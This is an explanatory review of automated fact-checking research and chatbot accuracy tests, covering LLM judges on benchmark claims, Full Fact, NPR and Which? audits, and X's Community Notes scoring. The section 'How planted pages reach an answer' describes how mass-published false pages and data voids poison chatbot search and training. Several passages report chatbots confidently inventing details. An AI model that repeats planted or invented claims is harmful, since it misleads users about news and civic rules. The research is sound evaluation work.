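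When the judge left a claim undecided, it had usually required more explicit proof than the annotators did. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the judge did not treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. For several AVeriTeC claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators labelled these claims false, but the judge left them undecided because the passages didn't mention the event itself. In other cases, it failed to check a percentage by dividing one number by another. Caution has some value in a public tool, but a tool that doesn't label a satirical site's story false is of little help to someone who has just received it.

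Larger models did not solve this problem. Pavlíček and colleagues had ten models, with between 9 and 122 billion parameters, judge claims using the same passages. Of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, the models left between 17 and 82 undecided, and the smallest model left the fewest. Eight of the ten sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted every passage they had confidently marked. All ten were open models smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody checked whether every set of passages contained enough evidence for a verdict.

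The researchers then repeated the main test with full collections, where the evidence was much harder to find. For the Wikipedia claims, the collection was a copy of Wikipedia cut into 20.8 million passages, and for AVeriTeC it was the archived web pages collected for each claim. The table shows the share of correct verdicts with one round of searching.

| Claims | Small collections of evidence | Full collections | Fall in points |
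|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (100) | 81% | 62% | 19 |
| FEVER 2.0 (93) | 74% | 57% | 17 |
| AVeriTeC (100) | 65% | 36% | 29 |

When it searched all of Wikipedia, the system did as well as before on claims for which evidence existed. Nearly all the loss was on the 65 claims that the annotators had marked "not enough information", where it was right on 14, compared with 49 before. The small collections often had nothing on the subject, so the judge rightly declined to decide. The Wikipedia search nearly always returned something related, and the judge treated it as enough for a verdict. The researchers did not check these new verdicts, so some may be defensible.

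On AVeriTeC, the system judged 20 of 66 false claims correctly, down from 42. The collection held every page the annotators had cited for only 39 claims, and all of those pages reached the judge in just six cases. In the small collections, the judge received the annotators' answers, which sometimes plainly stated the fact-checker's conclusion, while in the full collections it received raw text from web pages. That change may account for part of the 29-point fall.

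More searching did not recover the loss. In the full collections, an agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim and raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 36% to 42%, but did worse than a single search on FEVER 2.0. These differences are about as large as the system's inconsistency between runs. When the researchers ran the single search a second time, the judge received the same request for 292 of the 293 claims and gave a different verdict for 32. A person who asked such a tool the same question twice could get different answers from the same evidence.

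The team had used all 293 claims while developing the system, and with about 100 claims in each set, the test could detect only large differences. A repeat on 714 new Wikipedia claims also found no gain from the agent.

### How much better evidence would help

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that the main weakness is the search for evidence. They had two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model judge claims from four collections, using passages found by a simple keyword search. When they replaced those passages with evidence chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points.

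They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable 2026 model from Anthropic, on 63 AVeriTeC claims, with the same instructions each time:

| What the model received | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81% |
| The claim and the passages found by keyword search | 38% |
| The claim and the annotators' evidence | 87% |

Models did much worse with poor evidence than with none, probably because the instructions offered "not enough evidence" as a verdict. A model that gives that verdict after receiving three irrelevant passages is following its instructions, but it is marked wrong when the answer key lists the claim as "refuted".

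The 81% score with no evidence does not show that the model could judge a new claim. The claims tested are several years old, so the model's training text may well have included fact-checks of them. Most AVeriTeC claims are also false, which makes "refuted" a good guess. Allowing the model a second search raised accuracy from 38% to 48%, still far below the 87% it reached with the annotators' evidence.

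These findings are compatible with those of Pavlíček and colleagues. The 14 to 22 points that the Llama models gained from perfect evidence and the 17 to 29 points that Qwen lost without it both measure roughly how much the models depend on good evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues had made the search easy, so the errors they found came after it. Those errors remain when the evidence is in place. Even with the annotators' evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 got 8 of its 63 claims wrong.

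A hypothetical example shows how weak searching and weak judgement combine. Suppose a system finds the evidence for half of all claims, and judges correctly 80% of the time when it has the evidence and 40% when it does not. Overall, it is right 60% of the time. Perfect searching would raise this to 80%, while judging the evidence it already finds perfectly would raise it only to 70%. Search is the bigger problem in this example, but fixing it alone would still leave one verdict in five wrong.

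Whether a search method works well also depends on the subject. The contest winner's system gave the right verdict for 57% of biomedical claims written by experts, but only 40% of climate claims from social media. A basic statistical program, trained on similar examples, got 60% of the climate claims right by looking only at their wording, without consulting any evidence. Usmanova and colleagues give the example of a post like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", which shares no words with the scientific abstract that would confirm it. The search returned an unrelated paper on sea-surface temperature. People who want a rumour checked usually write more like this than like a scientist, so scores on carefully worded claims probably overstate how well such a tool would serve them.

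Some of the measured error comes from the answer keys. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models classify 40 errors, and both marked 38% of them as mistakes in the key or matters of opinion. Because the keys are this uncertain, the researchers don't trust differences between systems of less than about five points.

### An archive that already contains the verdict

A system that uses an archive of published fact-checks has a much easier search. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek with PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" through "Half True" to "Pants on Fire", which it reserves for ridiculous falsehoods. The models could also answer "not enough information".

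The researchers gave the models each claim and the name of whoever made it, then repeated the test with web search for models that offered it. They also built an archive of about 24,000 short summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, they searched the archive by meaning and added the most similar summaries to the model's instructions. The table gives macro F1, which counts all labels equally, for some of the models. The last column shows scores with six summaries and no web search.

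| Model | Unaided | With web search | With the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| o1 (OpenAI, reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

Without help, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did little better. Three of the four beat their standard counterparts by an average of 0.06, and the fourth scored 0.03 lower. Web search greatly improved the scores of the OpenAI models but lowered those of Google's models, which almost never linked to a source.

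The low scores partly reflect PolitiFact's six-label scale. A model that answers "Mostly False" where PolitiFact chose "False" is marked just as wrong as one that answers "True". Professional fact-checkers might also score badly on this scale, since they often disagree about the same posts.

The archive raised macro F1 by 233% on average. However, every summary ended with a note giving PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim under test was among the first three results 96% of the time, so the model only had to recognise the matching claim and copy the label. The test shows that models are good at claim matching, the job that Full Fact's software does for its staff, but it gives almost no evidence of how they would judge a claim that nobody has checked. It therefore cannot show what DeVerna and colleagues conclude, that the models are limited by their access to the right information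 and can reason over it well enough once they have it.

To test reasoning over evidence, the researchers would have had to remove the verdicts from the summaries and exclude the article on the claim being tested. The web search scores have a milder form of the same problem, because 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Linking to an existing fact-check is sensible and saves people time when a rumour returns, but it depends on someone at PolitiFact having already checked the rumour.

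Even with the archive, the models were poor at recognising when they lacked information. The search sometimes failed to return the right summary, and the correct response was then "not enough information". The models seldom gave this response when they should have, and it was often wrong when they gave it.

In the same study, the two OpenAI models with web search cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news organisations and government websites. PolitiFact was the most cited site, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also among the most cited. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, gives most of the cited sites high reliability scores.

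The researchers measured political lean with a scale based on who shared links to each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. A site that only Democrats shared would score −1, and one that only Republicans shared would score +1. The most common score among the citations was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score, and the citations still leaned left when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. The scale reflects a site's audience, not its accuracy, and the reliable sites on a subject may have more Democratic readers. A Republican who sees mostly links to left-leaning sites may doubt the verdict even if it is correct.

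### What newer models get wrong

All the models in that study date from early 2025 or before. Models from 2026 do clearly better in tests that supply the evidence with the claim. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry to a contest on scientific claims that combined several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The entry scored 96.2% on the practice data. In the final test, it placed first in three of four categories and tied for first in the other. The team also found that the order of the published test items revealed the answers, and corrected for this.

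However, a model can give good reasons and still choose the wrong verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) broke the arguments of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3 on scientific claims into pieces and compared them with the arguments of human fact-checkers. Only 19% of GPT-5's pieces matched a human's, and the other two models matched less often. Most of the remaining pieces were still acceptable, because they were relevant, sufficient and based on the sources. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest share of acceptable pieces, 87%, yet did poorly at choosing the verdict. The Labor Day error also combined sound reasoning with the wrong label, and a user who reads only the label would not notice the mismatch.

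The newer models catch most false political claims but also reject many true ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-5.4 rated how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. The researchers used some of the same data to choose the cut-off between "true" and "false", which may have inflated the scores. The model caught 91% of the false and mostly false claims but recognised only 66% of the true and mostly true ones. Its macro F1 was 0.73, which isn't comparable with the six-label scores above because choosing between two labels is much easier.

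Only 201 of the claims were true or mostly true, so a "true" label from the model was weak evidence that a claim was true. These figures imply that the model labeled about 312 claims as true, of which about 180 were false.

Smaller and cheaper models label true claims false even more often. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested commercial models on 800 claims and reported their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims and the share of false claims that a model gets right. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.79, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.62 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.63. The two lower-scoring models labelled 68–70% of the true claims false. The researchers had switched off the OpenAI models' reasoning mode, so those models might do better in ordinary use. Companies have also released stronger models since.

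Rejecting true claims also does harm. DeVerna and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which AI fact-checks could make readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

Benchmarks don't show how often this would happen, because most of the claims in them are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 50 of them false, a model with GPT-5.4's error rates would flag 45 false posts and 326 true ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. Ordinary posts are probably easier to recognise as true than the disputed statements PolitiFact selects, so the share of correct flags could be higher. A fact-checker could still use such a model to narrow down what to read, since it would rule out 629 of the 1,000 posts, only 5 of them false.

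## Testing public chatbots on news and civic questions

Teams in the AVeriTeC contests submitted finished programs, and the organisers already had a verdict for every claim. Public chatbots are harder to test because the company behind one can change its model, instructions or web search at any time, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Users also ask many questions that don't involve checking a claim, such as whether they need ID to vote or how to invest their savings.

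### The same 22 questions every day

In autumn 2026 Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot benchmark. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks, which comes to 1,540 answers per model, and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested.

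Asking a chatbot the same question every day reveals errors that a single test would miss. If it gives a wrong answer on one day in ten, at random, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the error, while 70 daily tests are almost certain to catch it. Someone who asks only once has a one in ten chance of getting the wrong answer and can't tell from that answer alone whether it is wrong.

Full Fact marks answers against five criteria. To illustrate them, suppose a chatbot is asked "Do I need ID to vote?" and replies, "Yes. You must show photo ID, such as a passport, to vote in the UK." At the elections of May 2026, people voting in person needed photo ID for council elections in England, but not for the Scottish Parliament or the Welsh Senedd. Northern Ireland requires it at every election.

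- Factuality is about whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence. The reply is right for a council election in Leeds and wrong for a Scottish Parliament election in Glasgow.
- Transparency covers sources, uncertainty and the separation of fact from opinion. The reply cites nothing and gives no hint that the rules vary.
- Timeliness is about whether the information is current. England introduced the requirement in 2023, so a model that relied on older text might wrongly answer "no". The government has since announced plans to accept bank cards, so a list of valid documents can also go out of date.
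- Consistency means giving materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings. A chatbot that gives this reply on Sunday and a correct one on Monday fails, although Monday's answer is right.
- Civic responsibility covers balance on democratic questions and whether the answer helps people take part. The reply could keep a Scottish voter without a passport at home. If the question were whether ID rules are fair, a marker would look for both the case about fraud and the evidence on people turned away.

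This reply loses marks under several criteria for a single omission, the difference between the nations. Separate marks are still useful because they help identify different remedies, such as citing the Electoral Commission or asking where the user lives.

Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic subjects. However, they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The chatbots also did not attribute claims to sources consistently, and a handful of answers were clearly inconsistent. One model stopped giving a coherent answer.

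Chatbots probably mistake England's rules for UK-wide ones because of the text available to them. More than four in five people in the UK live in England, and many pages about "UK" rules describe only England. The mistake is hard for users to notice because the answer cites a real rule and is correct for most people.

A set of 22 questions can show how stable a chatbot's answers are, but it covers few subjects. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) covers many more, with 22,000 question-and-answer pairs about British government services, including benefits, taxes and immigration. The Open Data Institute, which worked on the benchmark, reports that every model's answers varied greatly in quality, with a long tail of poor ones. Giving the models example answers made their replies shorter and less accurate.

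### Asking about claims before the fact-check exists

Official websites answer questions about voting rules, but a chatbot has much less to go on when asked about a picture that began circulating that morning. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing how chatbots handle such new claims. Just before publishing a fact-check, the reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. Full Fact asked the question again after the article appeared.

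In August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months. It counted errors by claim, so one entry can cover several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real, and this counts as one error. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from the list.

Of the 33 errors made before publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos, and 23 involved Grok. In most cases, the chatbot presented something fake or miscaptioned as genuine. ChatGPT described a scene from an Egyptian television series as real footage of an Israeli soldier, and Grok presented an AI-generated picture as showing Jewish charity ambulances on fire in London. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error, labelling real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

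Publishing the fact-check often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly afterwards. But the models made the other six errors on the list after publication. Two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of Earth was a photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

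OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method, and X did not respond. Full Fact had used the API, the interface through which other programs call a model, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it retested the same claims on its own website, the answers consistently debunked them.

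OpenAI's point about links is fair, because a model that receives only a link may never see the picture. In that case, it should say so. But when Full Fact asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT named a street in Tel Aviv and the date on which an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted the footage. Google ran its retest after Full Fact's articles were online, so the retest does not show what users would have read before then. The newest of the three Gemini models still did better, appearing in seven of the 33 entries, compared with ten and eleven for the older two.

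### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American public broadcaster ran in July with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

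One test put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR checked whether each answer began by directly rejecting the falsehood, accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It rated answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

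The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the story unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%), according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The remaining chatbot answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled.

In one example, Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none, but doubted that it does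 much good after so much repeated disinformation.

The marking was lenient toward the search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story, so a page with one good link and several bad ones passed, even though the reader might click a bad one. But 30 of the 120 pages came from Yandex, a Russian company. If Yandex had produced 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed as rarely as the chatbots. The test also used only 15 stories, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the gap between the search engines and the chatbots.

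The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked most of the stories, but they did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. People who want ordinary links may read a summary because it comes first, and Google does not let them turn it off.

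The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured what people learned rather than the accuracy of chatbot answers. Participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Their belief in true statements rose and their belief in false ones fell, and these changes were almost exactly the same with either tool. The result is reassuring for established political issues, on which plenty of information is available, but it is weaker evidence about recently fabricated stories.

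### Money, health and voting

Errors in everyday advice can cost people money even when nobody intends to deceive them. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, including whether the answer advised seeing a professional.

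| Tool | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 |
| Google's AI Overviews | 70 |
| Gemini | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 64 |
| Meta AI | 55 |

The scores combine all five qualities, so ChatGPT's 64 does not mean that 36% of its answers were wrong. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, and Which? adjusted their score for this.

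The researchers also planted mistakes in some questions. They asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although people could put only £20,000 a year into these tax-free savings accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?*, written for Which?, that Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI all corrected it. Meta AI did so despite having the lowest overall score, so a tool's ranking is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly.

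Other answers gave advice that a user would have little reason to question. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. Meta AI advised against using vaping to quit smoking, contrary to the National Health Service's recommendations. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the free government service for tax refunds alongside companies that charge high fees.

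Which? also surveyed 4,189 British adults. About half (51%) used AI to search the web, and 47% of those users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Among frequent users, this rose to 65%. They may have found that the tools are usually right, but that impression doesn't account for errors they never noticed. A third of respondents thought that AI draws on authoritative sources, yet Google's AI Overviews used a three-year-old Reddit thread to advise on when to book flights.

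Errors in voting information are even more serious, since a voter who misses a deadline cannot correct the mistake later. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group carried out for a non-profit organisation. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers to practical questions about voting were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about which day to vote. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

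Longer answers give more room for error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026), a Washington Post investigation found fictional races and wrong congressional districts in such guides. Each US state and district has its own deadlines and candidates, so a chatbot can make the same kind of mistake as with the four nations of the UK.

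### Why the error rates range from 7% to 45%

NewsGuard and a group of broadcasters have published much higher error rates than NPR did. NewsGuard (2025) regularly audits ten leading chatbots with questions about false claims in the news. In its September 2025 report, the chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. One likely reason is that they had gained web search and now answered questions about recent events that they would once have declined.

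In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Journalists assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* notes that the chatbots were nevertheless becoming more accurate.

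| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, 2026 | Foreign propaganda | Not challenging the false story at all | 7% |
| Voting study in Bot Mutiny, 2026 | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | The news | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |

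Much of the range comes from differences in what was counted as a failure. The most common problem the EBU and BBC found was sourcing, such as missing or misleading attributions, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. NPR's 7%, which it used to compare chatbots with search engines, covers only answers that did not challenge the false story at all. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures, which brings its total to about 25%. This broader measure is more like the EBU and BBC's measure of major accuracy problems, and the two results are similar, although the questions were quite different.

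A chatbot's failure rate also depends on how the questions are worded. According to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*, a 2024 NewsGuard audit used neutral questions, leading questions and requests written as if by someone trying to produce disinformation. For example, a chatbot that failed on 10% of the neutral questions, 20% of the leading ones and 75% of the malicious requests would have an average failure rate of 35%. Someone sincerely checking whether a story was true would ask only the first two kinds of question, for which the average is 15%. The malicious requests measure the real but separate danger that propagandists will use a chatbot to write their material. Failure rates can also vary by language, since NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English.

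The version of a chatbot can also affect its answers. Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* covers the free versions of eight chatbots because most people use these. Free versions may run smaller models or search less often. OpenAI told Which? that people researching products should select ChatGPT's search tool, and Which? notes that such options are often off by default. A company can therefore truthfully say that its product does better with the right settings, even though many users get worse answers.

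### How planted pages reach an answer

People who want to mislead a chatbot's users can try to influence what its web searches return. Suppose someone invents a story that a minister has secretly bought a villa and publishes it on 100 websites in slightly different words. When a user asks about the minister's villa, keyword search and search by meaning both favour the planted pages, because no other pages cover a purchase that never happened. If the program gives the model ten passages, all ten may tell the invented story and appear to confirm one another independently.

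Researchers call a subject with little reliable material a data void. Lateral reading can fail there too, because a person who checks other sources finds the same unreliable pages. Planted pages can also affect a model's answers without any search if a company trains the model on them.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to NewsGuard, the network mainly aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly. Lawfare adds that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, which makes them harder to filter out.

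The results so far suggest that planting false stories works mostly where reliable coverage is thin. In the NPR test, the AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, and the chatbots still rejected most of the stories. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. They may have caused the failures, but stories covered only by state media would also be harder to debunk because there are no other sources to check. Anthropic replied that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict.

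Abu-Fadel reports that in research by Wack and others, models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other journalists also cover, so the fact-checks don't explain all of the difference. But the difference fits the changes that Full Fact saw after publishing its articles. If fact-checking organisations shrink, as Full Fact has, chatbots will have fewer articles to find.

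Chatbots can also pick up false claims from pages that don't come from a government. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London. One Gemini model correctly said there were no such reports, but then claimed that the King had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Tech Times UK reports that some chatbots repeated misinformation about the midterms from AI-generated websites.

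The page linked in an AI answer does not always support it. In a study of Google's AI Overviews by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, which NPR cites, about one factual claim in nine was not supported by the cited sources. Most of these unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better. He now often starts with AI tools on unfamiliar subjects, partly because they can find debunks in other languages.

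### Independent tests and the companies' replies

Full Fact argues that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". It cites the head of Microsoft's AI division, who told the BBC that there is broad agreement on the need for independent auditors and that they cannot be embedded in the companies. Users are badly placed to check chatbots themselves. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the ODI's warning that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system knows better than they do.

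Companies often reply that these tests do not reflect normal use, though they do not dispute that errors occur. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. NPR did choose difficult questions, so its failure rates do not apply to everything people ask. However, Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* quotes Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews. If one user in a thousand asked such a question in a month, that would be 2.5 million people.

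Companies also correct the specific answers that testers show them. Google said it had already updated some of its answers, and the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. These fixes help the next person who asks the same question, but they make the question less useful for testing, because a higher score may mean only that the company fixed that answer.

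Full Fact plans further reports over the next year and publishes its 22 questions and its own model answers, which lets outsiders check the marking. Outside checks matter because the testers have interests of their own. Fact-checkers and broadcasters compete with chatbots for the public's attention, Full Fact has received much of its income from Google and Meta, and NewsGuard licenses its data to technology companies. But AI companies can also read the questions, so Full Fact would need to add unseen ones to find out whether chatbots have improved in general.

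## Community Notes written by AI and rated by people

AI writes more than half of the corrections that appear under posts on X, but each one appears only after volunteers have rated it helpful. Chatbot users, by contrast, receive answers that nobody else has reviewed.

Community Notes, a system of corrections that Meta later adopted, began in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. People wrote all the notes until September 2025, when X began admitting AI writers.

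### How ratings become a decision

If X simply counted votes, the political side with more raters could choose the notes. Its algorithm instead looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. As Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains, it turns each rating into a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and predicts that number with a sum:

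predicted rating = baseline + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The baseline is how readily raters in general mark notes as helpful, and leniency is how far one person departs from that. The viewpoints are positions on a scale with zero in the middle. The algorithm has no information about raters' politics. It places people who rate alike on the same side of zero, and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the sides align closely with left and right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, so the algorithm already predicts a good rating. Only support beyond that prediction raises the note's quality score.

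Every hour the algorithm searches for the values of quality, leniency and viewpoint that best fit the ratings of about 1.5 million people on about 3 million notes. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for quality and leniency as for viewpoint. When either shared politics or good quality could explain the praise for a note, it therefore favours shared politics as the explanation.

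X shows a note if its quality score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks, such as having enough helpful ratings. A note with a quality score of −0.08 or lower counts as not helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Other notes stay in a category called "Needs More Ratings".

Suppose 100 people each rate two notes. Eighty are in group A, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 are in group B, with a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.2, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. Everyone rates each note either helpful or not helpful.

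| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from group A | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from group B | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 70% |
| Quality | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For note 1, the average rating is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, so 0.2 + quality + viewpoint = 1 and 0.2 + quality − viewpoint = 0. Adding the two equations gives a quality of 0.3. For note 2, both groups average 0.7, so viewpoint is 0 and quality is 0.5. Note 2 appears even though fewer people liked it.

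This calculation leaves out the penalty on quality. Laprevotte shows that it works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that add nothing to its score:

quality = average support × n / (n + 9)

Here n is the number of ratings, and average support is their average after subtracting the baseline, leniency and shared viewpoint. With 100 ratings, note 2 scores 0.46 and still passes. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.34 and stay hidden. It would need 36 ratings to pass, and even a note that everyone rates helpful needs nine. A "somewhat helpful" rating from an average rater is only 0.3 above the baseline, less than the required 0.40, so this mild approval can cause a visible note near the threshold to be hidden again.

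### What a note does to a post, and when

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of the effects of visible notes. In one, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In the other, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post.

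Notes reduce reposts much less when they appear late. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, cite earlier work in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if the note came within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it came after about 48. Laprevotte puts the average delay at 26 hours and reports that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note halves the remaining reposts after 80% have already happened, it prevents only a tenth of the total. Professional fact-checks can be even slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after the false story first appeared.

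### How an AI writer qualifies

Anyone with a suitable X account can connect a program to X's AI Note Writer API to propose notes. Raters see these notes labeled as AI-written. AI writers can propose notes only on posts they classify as misleading, so they cannot use notes to confirm that a post is true.

A new writer must first pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent test notes:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
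- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings, scores whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of notes that people had rated helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues counted.

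X then gives the writers feeds of posts that users have questioned. The smaller feeds contain posts that several people have asked for a note on, while the largest also includes posts that may have been questioned only by someone asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether they are true. Every writer gets the smallest feed. To get the others, a writer needs at least 100 notes and a good enough record with raters.

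| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a helpful human note that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

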